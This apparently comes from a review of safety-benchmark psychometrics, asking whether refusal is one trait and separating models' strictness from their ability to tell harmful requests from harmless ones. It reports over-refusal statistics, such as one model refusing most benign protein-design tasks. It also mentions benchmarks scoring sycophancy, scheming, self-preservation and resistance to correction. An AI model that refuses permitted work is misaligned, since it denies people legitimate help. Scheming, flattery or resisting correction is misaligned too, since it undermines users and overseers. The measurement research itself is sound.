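One might expect a suite that tests both truthfulness and refusal to need more than one factor. Stewart and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the tendency to refuse harmful requests is itself a single trait. Four of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety could measure this tendency, but only HarmBench is hard enough to separate the models on the leaderboard.

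The analysis used the HELM Safety leaderboard's results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items, and counted a response as a pass only if both of the leaderboard's judges gave it full marks. HarmBench divides the items into three types. The 199 standard items make a harmful request directly, the 99 contextual items embed it in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items ask for copyrighted text. A second classification sorts the same items into seven topics, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

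Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest, and checked how well each one predicted the hidden responses. They did this for five different random splits. Their main measure was log-loss,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)} \ln p_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden responses and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the fitted model gave to what language model $i$ actually did on item $j$. Lower is better. Someone who ignored all differences between models and items, and always predicted the average pass rate of 67%, would score about 0.63.

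| Item response model | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch (all items discriminate equally) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum pass rate for each item) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, any item on any dimension | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per topic | 7 | 0.255 |

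The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case for three dimensions. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training responses at least as well. But the published AIC values imply log-likelihoods of about −12,000 for the two-parameter model and −8,100 for the Rasch model, which means the two-parameter model fit worse. The fitting procedure probably missed a better solution, which would make 0.470 a poor guide to how well a one-dimensional model can perform.

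Stewart and colleagues treat the three-parameter model as the strongest version of the one-dimensional view, so the fair comparison is its log-loss of 0.322 against 0.258 for the three-dimensional model. The three-dimensional model had the lower loss in all five splits, from each of 20 random starting points. The geometric mean probability given to the response that occurred rises from 72% to 77%, a real but modest improvement. Compared with always predicting the average, the one-dimensional model achieves 83% of the three-dimensional model's reduction in log-loss, though part of that comes from accounting for which items are hard.

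The number of dimensions is less certain than the need for more than one. Statistical models that let any item load on any dimension did no better with ten dimensions than with three. They also predicted worse than the model with one dimension for each of the three types of request, probably because their thousands of extra parameters fitted noise in the responses of 81 language models. Sorting the items by topic worked about as well as sorting them by type of request. Stewart and colleagues preferred sorting by type because it needs fewer parameters.

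In the three-dimensional model, the standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, but the copyright factor correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. This is plausibly because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training, so failure on these items depends on memory as well as willingness to comply. If copyright explained all of the extra structure, refusing dangerous requests could still be a single trait, with HarmBench also measuring something else.

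To test this, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared a one-dimensional model with a two-dimensional one that separates standard from contextual requests. The two-dimensional model did better in all five new splits, and log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278. The typical probability assigned to the actual response rose only from 74.6% to 75.7%. The researchers interpret this as evidence of leftover structure, which does not by itself establish two distinct traits. It would also help to know how the Rasch and three-parameter models perform without the copyright items, since the two-parameter model did so badly on the full set.

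The extra dimensions may also have improved prediction partly because some of the 81 language models are closely related. DeepSeek-R1 appears twice, once with its reasoning hidden, and two Claude models each appear with and without extended thinking. Stewart and colleagues held out individual responses rather than whole language models, so a fitted statistical model can use one version's responses to help predict the other's, and more dimensions give it more ways to do that. This is less of a problem for the three-dimensional model than for the exploratory ones because its dimensions follow HarmBench's own categories. Holding out whole language models, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

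### The evidence for a single dimension

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, covering 18 categories of harm. They tested 61 configurations of 16 commercial models from five developers. A language model graded the responses, and the researchers converted the grades to safe or unsafe.

The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the study's threshold of 3. The study also reports a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure of 0.942 out of a possible 1. This statistic compares the correlations between items with the correlations that remain after controlling for all the other items. A high value means the items share enough variance to make factor analysis worthwhile, but it does not indicate how many factors they share, since data with two strong factors can score just as high as data with one.

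A more relevant check looks at what one dimension leaves unexplained. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between each response and the prediction of their item response model, then correlated these differences between pairs of prompts. The average correlation was 0.027 for prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories. By convention, only values above 0.2 indicate a problem. So once a model's overall level is known, its record on one prompt about weapons says very little more about its record on another. (The item response model also adjusts each language model's level for each language, so "one dimension" here refers to kinds of harm rather than to languages.)

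Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism rather than separate circuits for each topic. Eigenvalues cannot establish this, because they describe only differences between models. The evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from other research the paper cites, which traced refusal to a single direction in a language model's internal activity.

The ratio fell to 3.31 when the analysis was repeated on XSafety, with 3,080 prompts, 14 categories and 53 configurations. XSafety covers more than plainly harmful requests, including attempts to hijack the model's goal, so it may measure more than one dimension. The repeat also used one response per prompt instead of ten, and the study's simulations had shown that single responses can hide a true general factor. The lower ratio could come from the broader content or from the single responses.

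Petrova and Burden ran a much broader study, with 904 scenarios that they wrote or generated. Many are conversations with several turns that make it harder for the model to behave well. In one, a user claims experience at a start-up accelerator and presses the model to withdraw its criticism of a flawed business plan. The scenarios test 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming. A language model judged 24 models from nine developers on a scale from 1 to 5.

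The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Parallel analysis kept only the first, whose eigenvalue was 22.28 against a random threshold of 5.34. Every behaviour except self-preservation loaded on it in the same direction. Petrova and Burden interpret self-preservation's loading of −0.11 as a possible tension between self-preservation and general alignment. With 24 models, however, unrelated scores can easily correlate at plus or minus 0.4, so it is safer to say that self-preservation shows no clear relation to the other behaviours.

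Of the four studies, this one provides the best evidence for a general factor, but 24 models give it little power to detect a second. In random tables with 24 rows and 37 columns, the second eigenvalue can reach about 4.4, or 12% of the variance. The first component explained 60%, so parallel analysis would have kept a second only if it explained nearly a third of the remaining 40%. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the sample is small and the structure may not be stable.

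A general safety factor could reflect developers applying similar training to all the behaviours being tested. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a similar problem for capability tests. It notes that human test-takers come from a natural population, whereas engineers design each new model to improve on earlier ones and laboratories optimise for known benchmarks. This argument also applies to safety tests.

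### Does the range of behaviours explain the disagreement?

The obvious explanation is that narrow tests find one factor and broad suites find several. The four studies do not line up that way.

| Study | Test-takers | Behaviours | Main result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models | Refusal, over-refusal, truthfulness, contextual harm | First factor explains 47% | At least two dimensions |
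| Stewart and colleagues | 81 models | Refusal of three types of request | Log-loss of 0.322 with one dimension, 0.258 with three | More than one |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | Refusal in 18 categories of harm | Eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 | One |
| Petrova and Burden | 24 models | 37 behaviours in six categories | First component explains 60% | One |

Stewart and colleagues found several dimensions in a single benchmark, while Petrova and Burden found one across 37 behaviours. A suite's breadth seems to matter less than whether it contains tests that reward opposite responses, or tests that depend on something other than what the rest have in common.

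OR-Bench-Hard is the clearest case of a test that rewards answering instead of refusing. MultiJail contains no such test, since a safe response to its prompts is always some form of refusal, and none of Petrova and Burden's six categories is about over-refusal. If either study had added a large set of harmless requests that look harmful, it might well have found a second factor.

The agent benchmarks from the previous section fit this account too. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks that ask a model to judge records, resist planted instructions and refuse harmful tasks. A model needs different things to do well on each. Their panel was too small to show how many factors there are, but it showed no sign of the strong positive correlations that Petrova and Burden found.

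HarmBench's copyright items also stand apart, in their case because they depend partly on memory. Without them, HarmBench looks much more like MultiJail. In the seven-topic model, most correlations between the other topics are between 0.65 and 0.85, so language models that refuse to help with cybercrime generally also refuse to help with chemical weapons. This agrees with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that harm categories add little. MultiJail has no copyright category, and the examples in their paper are mostly short, direct questions like HarmBench's standard items. The two studies' results therefore agree on direct requests for dangerous help. Any disagreement would be about how much importance to give the contextual items.

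The strong general factor in Petrova and Burden's data may have other causes. The same judge applied the same scale to every behaviour, which can make scores rise together. The factor also correlates at 0.72 with an index of general capability. The shared judging method and general capability could each raise the average correlation without any shared safety trait, and either would affect a broad suite as much as a narrow one.

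### Sixteen models or sixty-one?

Zhang and colleagues counted different sampling settings of the same model as separate test-takers. This makes their result look more precise than it is, but it is unlikely to have caused the high eigenvalue ratio. Copying every model equally often leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and 14 of the 16 models appear exactly four times.

When Zhang and colleagues refitted their item response model to the 16 base models, the safety ranking barely changed, and the share of models that were least safe in English was similar (37.5%, compared with 36.1% of the configurations). This check does not show how many dimensions there are, because the refitted model again gives every base model a single overall level, which assumes a general dimension instead of testing for one. The published comparison also includes no eigenvalue ratio.

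*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treats repeated runs more cautiously, weighting each row by 1/15 so that every model counts once. Its effective sample is therefore 25 models, although its table has many more rows.

The bigger concern is that two of those 16 models, the Grok models that answer without a reasoning step, are much less safe than the rest. Their average safety level was −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations, and they gave unsafe responses to 35% of the English prompts. When two models fail far more prompts than the others, almost any pair of prompts will correlate positively, because those two models tend to fail both. The first component may then largely separate these two models from the other 14. Recomputing the ratio without them would show how much of it they account for.

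### How a one-factor model can fail when the first factor is large

The studies also used different tests for a single factor. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the first dimension is much larger than the second, while Stewart and colleagues checked whether further dimensions improve prediction at all. The first dimension can easily be much larger than the second even when further dimensions improve prediction.

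HarmBench itself shows this. The three correlations between its factors, 0.785, 0.451 and 0.603, form a small correlation matrix with eigenvalues of about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The first accounts for 75% of the variance and is 3.9 times the second. By the ratio rule, the three factors that Stewart and colleagues found would count as one dimension. (This is only a rough comparison, because it uses three estimated factors where Zhang and colleagues used the responses themselves.)

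*Analyzing the psychometric properties of the PHQ-9 using item response theory*, a study of a depression questionnaire, lists the eigenvalue ratio alongside an even more lenient rule, that one factor is enough if it explains at least 20% of the variance. The eight safety benchmarks would pass, since their first factor explains 47%. But some of them load positively on that factor and others negatively, and a one-factor model reproduces their correlations poorly.

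*Revisiting the Construct Validity of the DASS-21 in Thai Young People* reports a pattern close to MultiJail's in human responses to a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. The first eigenvalue was 8.009 and the second 1.081, a ratio of 7.4, compared with 7.37 for MultiJail. Even so, the first five eigenvalues all exceeded the average from random data. In a two-factor model, one factor combined stress with anxiety and the other captured depression, and the two correlated at 0.638. The large first eigenvalue shows that people with more anxiety usually have more depression too, but few psychologists would take it to mean that the two are the same thing.

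The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second also leaves out all the others. If each MultiJail model gave identical responses in all its settings, the 16 models would produce at most 15 eigenvalues above zero. With a ratio of 7.37, the first component could then explain anywhere from 34% of the variance, if the other 14 eigenvalues were equal, to 88%, if all but the first two were zero. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found a long tail in 14 scoring dimensions from Petri, a tool that uses language models to probe other models for bad behaviour. The first component explained 52.7% of the variance, but it took four components to reach 80% and six to reach 90%.

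One way round the choice between "one" and "several" is a measure that does not have to be a whole number. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ here stands for the eigenvalues. It equals 1 if a single component explains everything, and it equals the number of columns if all the eigenvalues are the same. For HarmBench's three factors it is 1.7. That seems a fair description of three types of refusal that overlap heavily without being interchangeable.

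Psychologists have more specific tools for the same problem, based on a bifactor model, which has one general factor and several group factors. *Psychometric comparison of five short forms of the DASS* uses two of them. Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain. Hierarchical omega ($\omega_H$) estimates how much of the variation in people's total scores comes from the general factor. In that study, an explained common variance of about 0.70 and an $\omega_H$ of about 0.80 count as signs that a test is close enough to one-dimensional for practical purposes.

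The made-up suite from the previous section shows how they work. It had 12 benchmarks in three groups of four, with correlations of 0.8 within groups and 0.5 between them. A general factor can explain 50% of the variance in each benchmark and a group factor another 30%, which leaves 20% unique to the benchmark. The explained common variance is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.3} = 0.625$$

For omega, the variance of the total score is the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix. Each benchmark contributes 1 for itself, 3 × 0.8 for the others in its group and 8 × 0.5 for the rest, so the sum is 12 × 7.4 = 88.8. The general factor contributes $(12\sqrt{0.5})^2 = 72$ of that, and

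$$\omega_H = \frac{72}{88.8} = 0.81$$

The suite therefore meets the guideline for omega and just misses the one for explained common variance. Its total score mostly reflects one general factor. But a one-factor model with equal loadings would predict a correlation of about 0.58 for every pair of benchmarks, when the true correlations are 0.8 for some pairs and 0.5 for others. With enough language models in the sample, any reasonable test of fit would reject the one-factor model.

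Adding similar models to a study makes small departures from a one-factor model easier to detect, but it does not systematically change the size of the first factor. As studies test more language models, they will probably reject a single factor more often, even if the correlations between safety benchmarks stay the same.

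## Is the shared factor just a tendency to refuse?

HarmBench and MultiJail contain only requests that a safe model should refuse. A model can score well on such tests because it recognises harm accurately or because it refuses many requests of every kind, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A factor shared by several of these tests is ambiguous in the same way. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model yes-or-no decisions, can separate the two explanations, but only if results on harmless requests are also available.

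### Two models that recognise harm equally well

Suppose that each request gives a model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on a higher value, d′, for harmful ones. The value d′ is the model's discriminability. The larger it is, the less the two curves overlap, and the more reliably the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

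Now take a strict model and a lenient model, both with d′ = 2:

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal threshold | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful requests refused | 93% | 69% |
| Harmless requests refused | 31% | 7% |
| Youden's J | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Youden's J is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. It is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that refuses both kinds equally often. Suppose two models have the same J, but the stricter one's refusal rate is 24 percentage points higher for both kinds of request. A benchmark of only harmful requests would score the stricter model 24 points higher, although it is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

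If a hundred models all had a d′ of 2 and differed only in their thresholds for refusing, every benchmark of harmful requests would rank them in the same order, apart from chance. Factor analysis of those benchmarks would find one strong factor, which would reflect only how readily the models refuse. A benchmark of over-refusal would rank the same models in the opposite order.

Researchers can estimate discriminability and strictness from the two refusal rates. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Then

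$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. It is −0.5 for the strict model and +0.5 for the lenient one, so lower values mean more refusals. Rearranging the formulas gives

$$z(H) = \tfrac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(F) = -\tfrac{d'}{2} - c$$

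A benchmark of harmful requests therefore cannot separate discriminability from strictness. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), two safety training methods produced models with matched HarmBench results, but one model refused 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and the other refused 99%.

The same two equations show how the refusal rates should relate across models:

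$$\text{Cov}\big(z(H), z(F)\big) = \text{Var}(c) - \tfrac{1}{4}\text{Var}(d')$$

The covariance is positive if models differ mainly in strictness, negative if they differ mainly in discriminability, and zero if the two balance. A correlation near zero therefore does not show that strictness is unimportant. If strictness and discriminability are uncorrelated, strictness accounts for a share $(1+r)/2$ of the variation in each transformed refusal rate, where $r$ is the correlation between the two transformed rates, so its share is half when $r$ is zero.

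### Where strict models refuse more of everything

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts for *SSP-Bench* instead of reusing published ones. Their safety test has 1,768 harmful prompts, many based on a database of real AI incidents. Their over-refusal test has 684 harmless questions whose wording suggests danger. For both tests, they favoured difficult prompts on which models disagreed.

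Models that scored higher on the safety test also refused more harmless questions, with a rank correlation of 0.836. By the formula above, strictness would account for about 92% of the variation. This figure is approximate, partly because the safety test also credits harmless replies that are not refusals. Five of the 24 models in the study are closely related Qwen 3.5 models with nearly the same pair of scores, which makes the correlation look better supported than it is.

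J and d′ follow from the published rates:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 0.83 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 1.3% | 0.50 | 2.3 |

Claude 3.5 and Grok 4 are real examples of the strict and lenient models. They are 31 points apart on the safety test, but almost level on J and close on d′. Llama 3.3 70B is lenient and also discriminates less well than the others.

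The same formula puts the share due to strictness at roughly 85% in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, where OR-Bench-Hard loads in the opposite direction from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that the original XSTest and OR-Bench results, which predate both studies, showed the same pattern, and takes them as a sign that a model's refusal rate is a trait of the model.

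Safety training can produce this pattern. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), fine-tuning two models on toxic prompts paired with refusals made them resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also began refusing more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. The paper's explanation is that the two kinds of prompt affect the network in similar ways during training, so learning to refuse one carries over to the other.

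But strict models do not score well on everything that suites call safety. Deniz and colleagues compared their safety ranking with that of the older aiXamine platform, which averages seven refusal tests and two tests that score the model's output with a toxicity classifier. The new ranking agreed well with the refusal tests (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.67), but not with the toxicity tests (−0.12) or the average of all nine (−0.02). The Qwen 3.5 models were among the safest on harmful prompts but the worst in the study at protecting personal data. Many of the privacy prompts asked for routine work, such as paraphrasing a patient's record, and gave no obvious reason to refuse.

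### Where the trade-off disappears

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and a harmless rewrite of each one. Another language model judged whether the responses violated medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models' rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

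The rank correlation between models' violations and over-refusal was −0.099. It would be close to −1 if models differed only in strictness, because those with fewer violations would refuse many more harmless instructions. Nakao and Takemoto concluded that safety and compliance with harmless instructions are largely independent.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached a similar conclusion from 21 openly available models and four benchmarks. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032. Some of the models fit the strictness account. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones. But Qwen2.5-7B was below 1% on both kinds of error, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of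 the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Changing Airavata's refusal threshold could not bring both of its error rates down to Qwen's, so these two models must differ in something other than strictness.

A third study, by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on protein-design tasks. Each task comes in three versions that differ only in the protein. The benign version concerns a human protein, and the dual-use version concerns a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. (The borderline version falls between them.) Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%, and they were a poor guide to J. The d′ and $c$ columns below follow from the published rates:

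| Model | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.1% | 4.3% | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but barely distinguished dangerous proteins from ordinary ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. These models therefore differ greatly in how well they tell dangerous proteins from ordinary ones, which is evidence that they differ in more than strictness.

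The same data support the strictness account in one respect. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between refusing benign tasks and refusing dual-use tasks is 0.88, even higher than in SSP-Bench. A safety factor built from the dual-use tasks alone would mostly measure strictness. Weidener and colleagues' warning about refusal rates is therefore what one would expect if there were a strong refusal factor.

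### Why the results differ

For all five correlations in the table, a positive value means that models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. In the last two studies, avoiding a violation or a harmful answer serves as a proxy for refusing.

| Study | Models | Correlation | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | 19 | 0.88 | Tasks that match the dangerous ones except for the protein |
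| Deniz and colleagues | 24 | 0.84 | Difficult questions with dangerous-sounding wording |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 0.67 to 0.77 | OR-Bench-Hard prompts, chosen because models often refuse them |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 | 0.10 | Ordinary robot instructions |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | 0.03 | Prompts from several benchmarks |

The difficulty of the prompts probably explains part of the gap. If the strict and lenient models are given harmless requests that look entirely innocent, with evidence centred on −2 instead of 0, the strict model refuses 0.6% of them and the lenient model 0.02%. Their thresholds are as far apart as before, but an over-refusal test made of such requests could hardly detect the difference. The difference is also hard to detect with plainly harmful requests. With evidence centred on 4, the strict model refuses 99.98% of them and the lenient model 99.4%.

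Over-refusal was rare in the hospital study, with an average rate of 11.9% and 44 of the 72 models below 10%. The rewriting procedure replaced each harmful action with one that helps the patient, so even a cautious model would probably refuse few of the instructions. The differences in over-refusal may therefore come largely from something other than caution, such as mistakes about what the robot can do.

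Al Hasan and Biswas had a similar problem with harmful requests, because several of their models almost never gave a harmful answer. Their scoring also counts any harmless reply to a toxic prompt as safe, so a model can pass without refusing, and the score is less closely tied to strictness. Across the five models in their published table, the correlation between the two kinds of error is −0.04, but it becomes −0.60 when one weak model, Airavata, is removed. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the change shows that a correlation near zero can depend on a single model.

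Using hard prompts may in turn exaggerate the role of strictness. Deniz and colleagues gave the most weight to prompts on which models disagreed. If models disagree mainly because some are stricter than others, this weighting favours prompts that bring out that difference. They selected the prompts using one set of models and ranked another, which prevents simple circularity but does not remove this bias.

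J also depends on which prompts count as harmful. Weidener and colleagues had a separate set of 15 control prompts that openly ask for a more harmful result, with no medical or defensive purpose. When these replace the dual-use tasks in the calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. The dual-use tasks could be part of legitimate research, so a model may help with them because of its developer's policy rather than because it fails to recognise danger.

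The correlation also depends on which models are included. Nakao and Takemoto found almost no trade-off across all 72 models, but a strong one among the seven Claude models (−0.893) and the seven Gemini models (−0.821). This makes sense if models from one developer have similar discriminability and differ mainly in strictness. Discriminability varies more across developers, and by the covariance formula, this variation can cancel the effect of strictness.

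The evidence for this explanation is thin. With seven models, the 95% intervals are wide, from −0.98 to −0.43 for Claude and from −0.97 to −0.18 for Gemini. Nakao and Takemoto also looked within these two families only after noticing the pattern in their data. A varied set of models cannot be the whole explanation, because the 134 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis came from many developers and still showed a strong trade-off. Prompt difficulty fits all five results better, but no study has varied it while keeping the models the same.

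The factor shared by difficult tests of harmful requests probably reflects mostly strictness, though models also differ in other ways. Researchers cannot tell how much of a suite's shared factor is strictness unless the suite includes difficult harmless requests.

### Refusal inside the network

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing one direction from models' internal activity stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This result may seem to settle whether the shared factor is just a tendency to refuse.

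In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later identified distinct directions for 11 sets of prompts, but strengthening any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that networks represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

These experiments changed one network at a time, so they do not show whether models differ in this internal control or in how well they recognise harm. Some of the difference between models may also lie outside the network. On RefusalBench's control prompts, all the refusals by Anthropic's models came from a content filter in the service. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat Anthropic's high refusal rates as a property of the whole service, which may combine the model's training with separate filters.

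### Scores that separate strictness from discriminability

The simplest remedy is to report refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests side by side. J combines them into one number without assuming bell curves, but it still depends on the threshold. For a model with d′ = 2, J peaks at 0.68 when the threshold is halfway between the curves. It falls to 0.16 if the threshold moves to −1 or 3, even though the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests just as well.

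Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of RefusalBench's benign tasks, while version 4.7 refused 76.6%, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues describe the change as a loss of calibration, and it did make the service worse for researchers with legitimate requests. But both versions refused every dual-use task, so the dual-use refusal rate could not rise. A lower threshold would therefore produce the same figures with no change in discriminability. For example, with d′ fixed at 3.3, moving the threshold from 0.44 to −0.73 would raise benign refusals from 33% to 77% while dual-use refusals stayed above 99.5%.

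Reporting d′ and $c$ together separates the two properties more cleanly if the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, but the estimates become unstable when a refusal rate is close to 0% or 100%. In SSP-Bench, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model handled fewer harmful prompts safely than the 1-billion-parameter version (85.5% against 93.8%) and had a lower J (0.85 against 0.90). However, its d′ was higher (3.8 against 3.3), which would mean that it is more lenient but discriminates better. That conclusion depends on about two refusals among 684 harmless prompts.

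Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimated d′ and $c$ for 13 models on HarmBench and XSTest. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. To avoid infinite values, they added 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each response total.

After accounting for the system prompts, differences between models explained 91% of the remaining variation in d′ and 94% in $c$. The prompts mostly affected $c$, which averaged 0.55 when they stressed answering and 0.30 when they stressed refusing. For a model with the average d′ of about 2.4, that drop in $c$ would raise refusals of harmful requests from roughly 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison between prompts, because Gupta and Tanwisuth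 tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

If d′ is known, it also gives the AUC, here the chance that a random harmful request carries more evidence of harm than a random harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$ and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. A d′ of 2 gives both the strict and the lenient model an AUC of 0.92.

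Another option is to build the comparison into the test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs nearly identical tasks for AI agents, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline or ask about. Most of the reasons for holding back are missing information or faulty tools, not malicious requests, but the scoring would work for refusals too. An agent gets credit only if it responds correctly to both tasks in a pair. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%. If the two responses in each pair were independent, the strict and lenient models would both score about 65%.

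## Is safety separable from general capability?

A model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones because it understands text better in general. If so, a safety benchmark would rank models in much the same order as a test of knowledge or reasoning, and the factor behind several safety benchmarks could be general capability. Treating that factor as a separate attribute because it has a different name would be an example of what psychologists call the jangle fallacy.

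*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study across safety benchmarks of whether safety is separable from general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, which a developer can easily do if a "safety" score rises whenever a model gets bigger.

### Capability correlations in 2024

Ren and colleagues ran 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on 26 openly available chat models. They standardised the scores and took the first principal component, which accounts for 70.8% of the variance. A model's capability score is its position on this component, and ranges from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer and computed its rank correlation with the capability score. They repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which have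 learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

| Benchmark | What a high score rewards | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from sentences chosen to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
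| BBQ, enough information | Picking the person the text points to | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making the same decision for different groups | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Not giving harmful help | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Not giving harmful help under attack | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| BBQ, too little information | Answering that it is impossible to know | −0.37 | 0.31 |
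| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 | −0.91 |

In the chat models, the 12 capability benchmarks have correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 with the capability score, even though they were used to define it. The safety benchmarks ETHICS and TruthfulQA fall well inside that range, and both correlate with the score more strongly than the mathematics benchmark MATH does. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability.

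They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 independent models, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.39 in either direction, so "low" roughly means "not clearly different from zero". The true margin is wider because eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen1.5 series and so aren't independent of each other. The data are enough to separate ETHICS from Discrim-Eval, but not to tell whether resistance to jailbreaks falls slightly with capability or is unrelated to it.

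### Which benchmarks follow capability

Most of the benchmarks that correlate highly with general capability have an answer key that rewards knowledge or careful reading. BBQ, for example, has two kinds of questions about the same social groups. When the text contains the answer, the question mainly tests reading comprehension, and the correlation is 0.77. When the text leaves the answer open, the model has to resist guessing from a stereotype, and the correlation is −0.37. The answerable questions are meant as a comparison for the others, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

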